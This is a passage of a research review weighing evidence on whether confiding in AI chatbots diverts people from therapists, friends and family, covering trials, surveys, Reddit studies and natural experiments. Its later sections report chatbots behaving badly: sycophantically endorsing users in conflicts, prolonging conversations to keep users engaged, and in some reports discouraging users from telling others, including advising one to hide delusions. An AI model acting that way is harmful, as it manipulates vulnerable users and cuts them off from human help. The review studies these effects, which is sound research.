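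Talking to the AI might also have contributed by helping the women find the words. But the researchers could not read the conversations, and they did not randomly assign the AI separately from the exercises and the mood diary. They also did not measure what the women said to therapists. The trial supports the claim that this kind of app leads people toward professional help, but it does not show whether confiding in the app played a part.

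Researchers would learn more from comparing the full app with a version that had the exercises but no conversation. If equal numbers of women went to therapists after using each version, the exercises or the self-assessments would be enough to explain the result.

### Friends and family

The trial provides less evidence about informal help. Women with the app felt less isolated, by about 0.2 standard deviations, on a questionnaire that covers both missing close company and lacking people to rely on. Women without the app went out for reasons other than work or school on 1.7 days per week, and those with it did so on about a third of a day more. None of this suggests that women with the app were withdrawing from other people.

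But someone whose depression lifts may feel closer to the same friends without talking to them more often, and going out could mean walking alone in a park. The published outcomes do not include whether the women told a friend or relative about their distress. The app could have reduced those conversations even as it made women feel less alone, if some of them now turned to the AI on their worst evenings. More than a third of sessions began between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., when many friends and nearly all therapists are unavailable, so a good deal of the use probably did not replace talking to someone.

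After three months, the researchers randomised the women who had the app a second time, extending access for half and ending full access for the rest. Six months after the start, the extended group had used the app for 68 minutes more on average. Their mental health was no better, and they were not detectably more isolated. But an extra hour over three months is too little to reveal much about dependence, since someone who confides in ChatGPT every night could spend that long on it in a few days.

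Mindsurf may be a poor guide to general-purpose chatbots for the same reason. Most of the women had stopped using it within two months, after learning some techniques they continued to practise, so they had little opportunity to make the AI a regular confidant. The same technology might lead people to therapists when offered as a short course but replace some conversations with other people when offered as a companion.

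### Ranking the trials by outcome

The table ranks the trials by how close their outcomes come to actual contact with people, closest first. Even the closest outcome is self-reported. Loneliness scores reflect how people feel about their relationships, not whether they have spoken to anyone.

| Outcome | Trial | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use of therapy | Angelucci and colleagues, six months | No app | 5.2 percentage points higher with the app |
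| Reported socialising | Fang and colleagues, 28 days | Other subjects or types of conversation with ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Social health and relationships | Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Loneliness | UBC, two weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | Fell with a student, unchanged with the chatbot |
| Stated preference, any human | Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Non-personal subjects | Moved from humans to AI after personal talk |
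| Stated preference, a stranger | Shi and colleagues, five minutes | Talking to a stranger | 70.1% chose AI after AI, 45.5% after a human |

The evidence for substitution is all at the bottom of the table. The increase in therapy should count for more than the change in preferences, because people often don't do what they say they would, as the Swiss study of help-seeking showed. If chatbots of every kind sharply reduced people's willingness to see a professional, the Mexican trial's result would have been very unlikely.

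However, the trials do not contradict one another, because they differ in more than the outcome. The trial that measured therapy tested a structured app that most women soon stopped using, while the trials that found a shift toward AI tested general-purpose models. They also concern different kinds of help, and asking people about therapists does not show whether they confided less in friends and family.

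## Surveys and follow-up studies of chatbot users

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so outside any study, and some have for years. Surveys can reach these people and ask about friends as well as therapists. But they chose to confide in a chatbot, so they may differ from people who don't.

### How common it is

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) probably provides the best estimate for young people. In November 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 from a panel that the research organisation RAND recruits through random samples of household addresses. Of these, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A year earlier, the same team found a figure of 13.1%, using slightly different wording. Among those who had asked for advice, 43% did so at least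 once a month and about 6% daily or almost daily.

Surveys of adults have produced higher figures. Ueda and colleagues surveyed Americans under 50 and found that 35.3% used AI at least one day in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. They recruited from a commercial online survey panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with software than most people. Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* gives a figure of 48.7%, but only among people who already used AI and said they had mental health challenges. These differences make it unwise to read the figures as a trend.

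Most adults in the survey by Ueda and colleagues still relied on other people. When asked to name up to three usual sources of support, 60% named family, 58% named friends and 19% named generative AI tools. People with no close friend to confide in were not clearly more or less likely than others to use AI for support. Among the AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 87% had at least one close friend to confide in, whom a chatbot could replace.

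### Keeping the chatbot secret

McBain and colleagues also asked the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice whether they had told anyone about it. About 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

These young people were asked whether they had told anyone about using the chatbot, not about the problem itself, so the result does not show that nearly two-thirds of them were struggling alone. A girl could tell her mother everything about her panic attacks without mentioning that she had also asked ChatGPT about them, just as she might not mention looking them up on Google. Many of the users had asked a chatbot only occasionally and may not have thought it worth mentioning.

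Another result from the same survey supports this distinction. Some users had spoken to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months, so they had not hidden their problems from everyone. Yet they were no more likely than other users to have told anyone about the chatbot (adjusted odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 2.35). The interval is wide, with fewer than 200 users in the comparison, but there is no sign that people who hide the chatbot also hide their problems.

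People may hide their chatbot use out of guilt or shame. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI and mental health. Many of the writers felt guilty or ashamed about turning to AI, even when it had helped, and used words such as "pathetic" and "embarrassing". Someone who feels this way might talk openly about depression but not mention the chatbot.

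Hiding chatbot use can do harm even when the problem itself is known, because a doctor who doesn't know that a patient has been getting advice from a chatbot cannot correct it if it is wrong. Some people also hide what they tell the chatbot. In interviews described in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025), many participants used chatbots to share things they did not feel comfortable telling other people, sometimes including their therapists. A survey could measure this by asking, "Have you told a chatbot about a problem that you have never told a person about?" and then asking the same people a year later whether they had told anyone since.

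### Users who had also seen a clinician

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, young people who had recently spoken to a clinician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). In the unweighted counts, 29% of chatbot users had spoken to a clinician in the past six months, compared with 21% of everyone else.

If chatbots usually kept young people away from clinicians, we might expect chatbot users to be less likely than others to have seen one, the opposite of what McBain and colleagues found. But they adjusted only for age, sex, ethnicity and where people lived. They did not measure distress, which is an obvious reason to consult both a chatbot and a doctor. We also don't know which came first, because the survey asked about ever using a chatbot but about seeing a clinician only in the past six months. The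 result does show that many users consult both, which rules out the idea that people who confide in chatbots have generally given up on professionals.

### Who sees a therapist less often

Ueda and colleagues addressed the question more directly. They asked their 511 AI users with experience of counselling whether they now saw professionals more or less often, and broke the answers down by how heavily people used AI.

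| Since starting to use AI, sees professionals | Everyone (511) | Currently in counselling (172) | In counselling only in the past (339) | Heavy AI users (83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less often | 28.4% | 15.7% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| About as often | 57.3% | 58.7% | 56.6% | 37.3% |
| More often | 14.3% | 25.6% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

Headlines are most likely to quote the 28.4% who said they went less often. The other 71.6% said they went as often as before or more often, and 118 of the 145 "less often" answers came from people who were no longer in counselling.

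Many of these people may have stopped therapy for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose a man began asking ChatGPT about his anxiety in 2023 while seeing a therapist, and in 2024 they agreed he was well enough to stop therapy. He would correctly answer "less often". Therapy usually ends, so the longer ago people started using AI, the more of them will have finished a course of treatment since. Among people still in counselling, those who went more often outnumbered those who went less often by 44 to 27.

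However, looking only at people still in counselling overcorrects, because it excludes some of the cases that the substitution hypothesis predicts. Anyone who quit therapy because a chatbot seemed good enough is now in the "only in the past" group, while anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to start therapy is likely to be in the "currently" group. The true share who cut back because of AI could be well below 28.4%, but the survey cannot show how far below.

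The researchers could have learned more by asking a similar question of the 756 other people in the sample who had seen a professional at some time but did not use AI for support in a typical week. If a quarter of them had also said that they were seeing one less often than two years earlier, most of the apparent effect of AI would disappear.

The published counts allow a rougher comparison. Of the AI users who had ever seen a professional, 34% were still seeing one, compared with 30% of the non-users who had. The difference could be due to chance, and AI users were more likely to have symptoms of depression or anxiety, which would tend to keep them in treatment. Still, if a large share of AI users had left therapy because of AI, their rate would probably be lower than the non-users'.

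The result for heavy users is more worrying. Ueda and colleagues defined heavy users as people who turned to AI for support every day, or for long periods several days a week. Half of them saw professionals less often than before, about twice the share among lighter users. Heavy users also had more than twice the odds of having had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so some of them may have badly needed a therapist.

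Substitution would produce this pattern, but so would losing a therapist and then turning to ChatGPT. Asking heavy users when their therapy ended and when their heavy use began would help distinguish the two. The survey also measured attitudes to each source of help. AI users viewed AI support more favorably than non-users did, but the two groups viewed human professionals about equally, which is some evidence that confiding in AI had not turned users against therapists. When heavy users imagined having a mental health concern, they rated AI and human professionals about equally.

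Liu (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Emotional Dependence and the Substitution Effect*, studied heavy reliance more directly by surveying professionals in large Chinese cities. People who felt more dependent on chatbots, for instance those who found it hard to stop using one when they were down, were less willing to consult a psychologist about serious emotional difficulties. Liu concludes that dependence reduces help-seeking, but the evidence is weak. Participants recruited one another, and only 84 of the 138 remained after Liu removed unusable answers and people who had never used a chatbot. Liu also measured everything at one time, so the survey can't show whether dependence reduced willingness to see a psychologist or whether people who were already unwilling came to depend on chatbots. The survey recorded only whether people said they would seek help, not whether they did.

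### Following the same people for a year

Surveying the same people several times can help to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said that they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship.

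Repeated surveys help researchers distinguish whether people become lonelier after using chatbots or use chatbots more after feeling lonely. A single survey would show only that lonely people use chatbots more. For example, two women might feel equally lonely in January, though one talks to a chatbot most evenings and the other never does. If the chatbot user is lonelier than the other woman by May, their loneliness in January cannot explain the difference. Researchers can also compare two people who use chatbots equally in January and ask whether the lonelier one uses them more by May.

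Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

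The two measures may have disagreed because the broader one was more stable, which left less change for chatbot use to predict. Four months may have been too short for it to change. The measures may also capture different things. A student in a busy shared flat could feel well connected overall and still feel emotionally isolated because none of her flatmates knows she is failing her course. If chatbots mainly replace personal conversations rather than time spent together, we should expect to see the effect in answers to the question about emotional isolation.

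The link from chatbot use to isolation may also have been a chance result. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution, and testing several measures makes a chance finding more likely. But chatbots may still have affected the broader measure, even though that result was not significant. The conclusion that loneliness leads people to chatbots is safer, because both measures support it.

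Even that conclusion holds only if nothing else caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. The researchers took account of major life events such as moving home, a break-up or becoming a parent, but a depression that begins slowly isn't that kind of event. It might lead someone to talk to a chatbot at night within weeks and to turn down invitations a few months later. The chatbot use would then predict the isolation without causing it. The researchers also didn't report whether people told anyone about their troubles, so the study bears on rehearsal and substitution only indirectly.

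If loneliness leads people to chatbots, users may look worse off in surveys even if chatbots did not harm them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research on companion chatbots in which confiding in the AI was linked to worse wellbeing, the reverse of what researchers usually find when people confide in one another. The researchers suspect this is partly because a chatbot cannot share anything personal in return. Another possible explanation is that lonely and unhappy people have more to confide.

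Another study used Reddit posts to compare users of Replika, a companion chatbot, over time with similar people who did not use it, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Replika users wrote more and more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. Matching people by their posts helps make the comparison fair, but it can't account for a crisis that someone hadn't yet posted about when they downloaded the app.

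### More phone calls, but no comparison group

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured social contact more concretely, by asking participants how often they had contact with other people. It followed 305 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, for about nine hours on average.

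| Average | At the start (305 people) | After ten weeks (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Times a week spent with someone from outside the household | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Times a week talked to someone on the phone | 1.98 | 2.41 |
| Number of people they could depend on or felt very close to | 1.84 | 2.18 |

Participants also became less lonely. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if time with a chatbot replaced time with other people. Hull and colleagues suggest that chatbots that draw attention to a user's existing relationships can lead the user toward those relationships.

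But the study had no comparison group, and people usually sign up for a mental health app when they are feeling especially bad. Many would have felt better and seen more of their friends ten weeks later without any app. Nearly half had dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have been the ones who were improving. About a quarter were in psychotherapy when they joined, which might explain some of the change. Two of the four authors worked for the company that makes Ash, and a third held shares in it.

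The results are therefore weak evidence that Ash increased social contact. But they make it less likely that using such a chatbot for several hours usually causes a sharp withdrawal from other people, at least among those who keep answering surveys. A randomised trial could usefully reuse the questions about visits and phone calls, and add one about whether the person had talked about anything troubling them.

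### What users say they would have done

Users' accounts can suggest why some people use chatbots in place of human help. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed for the research institute Data & Society used chatbots alongside therapy. Others used them instead of therapy because they could not afford or get a therapist, or did not trust one. They might call the chatbot a substitute for therapy even if they would never have seen a therapist without the chatbot.

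Other interviewees had someone to tell but chose the chatbot to spare them. One did not want to "burden" loved ones, and another did not want to be the friend who always complains. Their accounts fit the argument that a machine can keep people from finding out how willing their friends are to listen, although the interviews cannot show whether these people would have spoken up without the chatbot.

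Cost and availability probably do not fully explain why people confide in chatbots. In Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support*, Ueda points out that the American crisis line 988 is free, open all day and reachable by text, yet many young adults seem more comfortable talking to AI. But because 988 is called a suicide and crisis lifeline, someone who is miserable about a flatmate may not think they qualify.

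According to Aalto University's announcement of the Replika study, the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, many of whom used the chatbot to practise difficult conversations before having them with, for example, a supervisor at work. This is the clearest account of rehearsal from ordinary users, because the purpose of the practice was to prepare for a conversation with a person. The interviews show that rehearsal happens, but there were too few to show how common it is or whether people who practised were more likely to go through with the conversation.

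Online posts provide larger samples but less detail. Aghakhani and Rezapour used language models to pick out 5,126 Reddit posts from 47 mental health communities about using AI for therapy or emotional support. A quarter of these posts compared AI with human therapy. Of those, 639 described AI as worse, 478 as complementary and 163 as better.

*Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, a press release about this research, says that most users see the tools as supplements to therapy, not substitutes, but the counts do not support that. Three-quarters of the posts made no comparison, and among the rest "worse" was more common than "complementary". The categories also do not show what people did. A woman might write that ChatGPT is worse than her old therapist and still use it instead because she has lost her insurance. The language model that sorted these comparisons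 was also only moderately accurate when the researchers checked it against their own judgement.

Another problem with using forums to study this question is that they leave out people who confide in a chatbot and never mention it to anyone. Everyone who writes on Reddit about confiding in a chatbot has, in a sense, told other people.

### The search for a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control changes who can use something, and researchers compare the people it affected with those it did not. For chatbots, this could be an outage, a national ban or a launch that reached some places before others. No published study seems to have used such an event to measure changes in how often people visited therapists or called helplines. The closest examples concern online forums, where help comes from strangers or from professionals who answer in public.

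Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared the number of Reddit posts in the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the number in the same calendar months a year earlier. They counted posts in 26 communities where people ask for practical or factual advice, including medical and legal questions, and in 90 hobby communities about subjects such as knitting and houseplants. Posts asking for advice rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to posts in the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Software for detecting AI-written text found too little of it to suggest that machines had replaced many human posters.

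So people did not stop asking strangers for advice once a machine could answer. But asking whether a landlord can keep a deposit isn't confiding, and the launch period came before most of today's users had started talking to chatbots about their feelings. Ibrahim and Zaki describe two predictions about more personal communities, such as those for grief or suicidal thoughts. These communities might keep their members, who want recognition from someone who has been through the same thing, or they might lose members first, because a machine that does not judge is easier to confide in. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that they cannot clearly determine from the launch which kind of community lost more, because communities for personal support and for factual advice were already growing at different rates.

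That problem would affect many other natural experiments. To see how serious it was, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies. In communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, for example, posts fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's actual launch (p = 0.002). But these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, so the fall need not mean that people switched to AI. Anyone who finds that calls to a helpline fell after 2022 should likewise first check whether they were already falling.

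Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026), in *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, came closer to measuring professional help. They studied a large Chinese website where people post about their problems in public forums, licensed counsellors reply for free, and users can pay for private consultations. The site added an AI that replied to posts in one forum. The researchers compared activity before and after this change with activity on another platform and in earlier years.

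Patients posted more once the forum had an AI to answer them, although some of the increase came from people moving over from a neighbouring forum without one. Counsellors also replied more on average. Those who seemed motivated by income became more active, while those who seemed to reply for its own sake became less active. Paid consultations fell for counsellors who were inactive in the forum, but held steady or grew for those who became more active.

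This counts against the idea that an AI listener necessarily displaces human ones. If anything, quick replies from the AI seem to have brought in people whom counsellors could then help. But the gains and losses of different counsellors do not show whether patients as a whole paid for more help or less, since some may have switched from a quiet counsellor to a busy one. The setting also favoured human contact. Unlike in a private conversation with ChatGPT, counsellors could read what patients had written and step in, much like the doctors who received patients' screening results.

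A better natural experiment should be possible. If ChatGPT failed for several hours one evening, a crisis line could compare its calls and texts during those hours with those from the same hours in other weeks. An increase would suggest that some people had been using the chatbot instead of the line. But users could switch to Claude or Gemini, so a lack of change would be weak evidence against this. If one American state barred teenagers from companion chatbots and a neighbouring state did not, researchers could use records of visits to school counsellors and clinics to compare the two states over a longer period. To measure calls to friends as well, they would need to have begun surveying teenagers in both states before the law took effect.

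## What the chatbot says in reply, and whether users then contact someone

A chatbot can answer the same message by giving a helpline number, asking whether the user has told a friend, agreeing that nobody else would understand, or asking another question to keep the conversation going. These replies could have opposite effects on whether users contact anyone, but most surveys and trials of chatbots group them together. Researchers have only recently begun to study which replies people get and what they do next.

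### Why people with therapists confide in a chatbot

To lead someone to human help, a chatbot's reply probably has to address why they chose the chatbot. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American adults about their reasons. They based the questionnaire on Reddit posts about AI and distress, and recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All the respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Each had also had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, received emergency or inpatient care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed mental health condition.

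At the time of the survey, 71.3% of these people were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year. They could choose as many reasons as they liked for using AI.

| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
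| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Cost would probably rank higher in a sample where fewer people had managed to get care, since most of these participants had. But the figures suggest that many people had someone to tell and held back. At least 22% of the sample must have chosen the first reason without choosing the third, so they presumably trusted somebody and wanted to spare them. A list of therapists does not address that worry, or help the participant who feared that nobody would watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they were hospitalized.

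Among participants in care, 56% agreed that AI substituted for some support they would otherwise seek from another person or a professional, as did 81% of those not in care. These answers are guesses about what they would have done without AI, and "some support" could mean a single conversation. But if they are roughly right, some substitution is common among people like these.

The same people can also use a chatbot to rehearse. Participants in care agreed more strongly than the others that AI supplemented the support they got from people, and identified more with a description of someone who used AI to work out what to say in therapy (3.08 out of 5, compared with 1.93). One participant, who had therapy twice a week, said that without this preparation they spent almost the entire session getting to the core problem. A chatbot could save this person time with a therapist and also replace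 a call to a friend.

AI was the only source of mental health support for 33 participants (16.3%). Of these, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the other participants, and 70% were not in care. The other 30% were in therapy or on medication, so a few people must have answered imprecisely or not counted their treatment as support. Varadarajan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI had displaced other support or filled in where there was none. Either way, whether the chatbot's reply leads users to contact someone else matters most for this group.

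### A helpline number or a friend

For *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (2025), Campbell, Babb and colleagues posed as someone with a suicidal friend and questioned three chatbots in spring 2023. All three provided a hotline number, but only one mentioned 988, the American crisis line. When the researchers repeated the test in summer 2024 with a larger set of chatbots, the replies put more emphasis on 988. The study examined only the replies, so it does not show whether they lead anyone to call.

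In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants said a chatbot had at some time suggested professional or crisis support, and 85% said one had suggested contacting a friend, relative, peer or community group. The researchers compared how often participants remembered each suggestion with whether they reported contacting someone during or after their conversations with AI.

| What participants reported | Whom they contacted | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
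|---|---|---|
| Chatbot suggested professional or crisis support | A professional | 1.09 (0.66 to 1.86) |
| Chatbot suggested professional or crisis support | A trusted person | 0.91 (0.59 to 1.39) |
| Chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer | A trusted person | 2.00 (1.34 to 3.49) |
| Participant was already in therapy | A professional | 2.33 (1.56 to 4.44) |

Chatbots' advice to seek professional help had no detectable link with whether users contacted a professional or a trusted person. People whose chatbots more often suggested talking to a friend or relative were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. That suggestion was also more strongly linked with contacting a professional than advice to seek professional help was (p = 0.008).

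This result does not show that telling people to see a professional is useless. The first interval runs from odds about a third lower to odds nearly twice as high, so a useful effect could easily have gone undetected. About half of the sample was also in therapy, and someone with a weekly appointment would have contacted a professional whatever the chatbot said, so routine appointments may have hidden any visits that the advice prompted.

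The link between a chatbot suggesting a friend and the user contacting one is also weaker evidence of the suggestion's effect than it looks, because what a chatbot suggests depends on what the user has told it. Imagine a woman who mentions her sister while describing a row at work. ChatGPT asks whether she has talked to her sister about it, and she calls her sister that evening, as she would have done anyway. A man with no one to call mentions nobody, so ChatGPT gives him a helpline number, and he calls no one. Enough users like these would produce the survey's result even if neither suggestion had any effect.

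For professional help, the bias could go in the opposite direction and make the chatbot's advice look less useful than it is. The chatbot may recommend a therapist most persistently to users who keep saying they will not see one.

Participants were also recalling events from up to a year earlier, and those who had called a friend may have remembered the chatbot's suggestion better because they acted on it. Some may have called a friend first, told the chatbot about it and then been encouraged to call again. The survey had no question about what people discussed with the friend.

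A habit of agreeing with every question is a common problem in surveys, but it would not easily explain why only one kind of suggestion was associated with contacting someone, because participants rated both kinds on the same scale.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. When users confided something distressing but not dangerous, a chatbot could recommend a professional to a random half and ask the other half whom they might tell. A week later, both groups would report whom they had told and what they had said. No published study seems to have done this with a general-purpose chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from the Koko app, where responding to people's reasons for avoiding crisis services increased the number who said they had used one. This gives some support to the idea that a recommendation works better when it addresses the person's reasons for not seeking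 help.

### Those at most risk were least keen on a handover

Some people do not want the chatbot to refer them to someone else. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies showed crisis resources or connected the person to a human. The other three kept the conversation going, for instance by asking a few questions before offering more tailored help. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Participants were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

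The researchers then scored how far each participant favoured resources or a handover over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among people with at least two signs of high risk. On average, then, the people most likely to need a handover had almost no preference between resources or a handover and continued conversation. Participants were ranking replies to an imaginary message, and might want something else in a real crisis.

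Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people about using AI in a crisis and found little enthusiasm for helplines. More than half had never tried one, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. One participant was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call. None of the participants went on to call a helpline, but more than a third contacted a professional or someone they knew.

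Ajmani and colleagues explain this with the "stages of change" model, in which people contemplate a change, prepare for it, and then act. They argue that someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis has accepted that they need help but may not be ready to call anyone. The chatbot should therefore help them prepare, while making it less likely that they will harm themselves. The 16 clinicians and mental health advocates the researchers interviewed suggested small steps a chatbot could take, such as asking whether there is somebody the user could go to tomorrow, helping list people who might be supportive, or letting the user practise what to say.

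These suggestions resemble what happens in rehearsal and are consistent with the link between a chatbot suggesting a friend and the user contacting one. But Ajmani and colleagues settled on the model while analysing the accounts, and did not test whether a chatbot that followed it would lead more people to human help.

Suggesting that a user talk to someone close can also be bad advice. In 40% of the cases that Ajmani and colleagues studied, the crisis began with trouble in a relationship. One participant's problem was with a boyfriend who was also their only support. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ but had not come out to family or friends, expecting them to be judgmental. A chatbot that told either participant to talk to someone close might send them to the wrong person. It would do better to ask whom they could safely tell, and to suggest a professional or a helpline if there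 was nobody.

### When agreement leaves less to talk about

When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot's reply may also affect whether they still have someone to confide in. Researchers call an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

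An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments in more detail. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not. Those who got the endorsement were more convinced they had been right. Their willingness to make amends, for example by apologising, was 0.49 points lower on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 10%. But they rated the chatbot's replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

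The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may be why users were less willing to apologise, although the researchers studied this only as an exploratory question.

Apologising is different from confiding, and the experiments measured only intentions about past conflicts, most of them minor. But a man who never makes up with his brother may have nobody to tell when he loses his job. If sycophantic replies prolong many such quarrels, they could leave people with less human help even if no user chooses to confide in a chatbot instead of a person. So far this is only a plausible inference, because the researchers did not follow the relationships over time.

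*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined confiding more directly. In one of the experiments, 592 people described a personal situation and named a friend, partner or relative they would normally go to for advice. They then discussed the situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected that making the person they had named understand them would take more effort (by 0.18).

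The relief argument for substitution predicts this feeling of having talked enough, but the effect is small. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would feel it more strongly than one from the neutral group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers did not record whether people went on to have the conversation with their friend or relative, and someone who felt finished with a subject might still bring it up days later.

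Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who used a chatbot discussed personal subjects with it every other day, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The main comparison was again between a sycophantic version and a neutral one.

| After three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from close friends and family over AI | Smaller by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale |
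| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference |

As in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, attitudes changed but social contact did not clearly change. Time spent with friends also does not show how much people told them. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the comparison measures the added effect of sycophancy, which could be quite different from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

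A further experiment by the same team complicates the findings about quarrels. Among 1,099 people who read or discussed conflicts, a sycophantic chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Perhaps sycophancy can make people less willing to apologise without making them blame the other person more. The results may also differ because the experiments made different comparisons. One experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which used written scenarios, compared a sycophantic reply with one that agreed with most human judges that the user was in the wrong. Some of the difference it found may come from the benefits of being challenged. If so, making a chatbot neutral might help people's relationships less than those results suggest.

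Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it was the easiest to talk to and understood them best. A company that trained its models on this kind of preference would tend to make them more sycophantic, even if nobody there intended to keep users from their friends.

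### Prolonging the conversation and discouraging disclosure

A chatbot can also keep people from confiding in someone else by prolonging the conversation. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, focus groups and, for eight of them, a four-week diary. Several complained that the chatbot ended its replies with questions and would not let them have the last word. Two had told it to stop, and one of them got a reply even to that. Diary entries described sessions lasting from 15 minutes to four hours.

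One participant said that the chatbot's repeated questions made them spiral, and that talking to a human therapist afterwards resolved the problem. Someone without a therapist might have kept using the chatbot instead.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to maximise engagement, even when this harms users' wellbeing. The interviews are good evidence that some users feel this happening, but not of what the companies intend. A question at the end of a reply may also be a sign of good listening, since therapists ask many questions too. The researchers report that for most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their support rather than replacing it. They could use it when a therapist was unavailable or when a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend.

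In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 77% of participants said a chatbot had encouraged them to keep talking to it. Those who remembered this happening more often tended to rely more on AI (a correlation of 0.24) and to use it more in place of human support (0.19). These correlations are weak, and may partly arise because people who rely on a chatbot have more conversations in which it can encourage them to stay. Replacing human support was linked somewhat more strongly to chatbots acting like a human therapist (0.30), perhaps because this made a real therapist seem less necessary.

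Openly discouraging disclosure was much rarer. In the same survey, 14.4% of participants (29 people) said a chatbot had at some time discouraged them from talking to other people or professionals, or suggested keeping something secret from those people. In a Reddit post the researchers analysed, one user said an AI had advised them to tell nobody about their delusions because they would sound crazy. Such advice could keep someone from treatment they urgently need.

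But warning someone against telling a particular person can be sensible, for instance when that person is violent, which may be why six of the 29 thought that chatbots should behave this way. The survey did not collect the conversations or distinguish between chatbots, so the figure may include both good and dangerous advice, and it does not show how often any current model gives either.

Even rare replies can affect many people. Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. If a chatbot discouraged one in a thousand of them from telling someone, that would be about 1,200 people.

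### The Raine case

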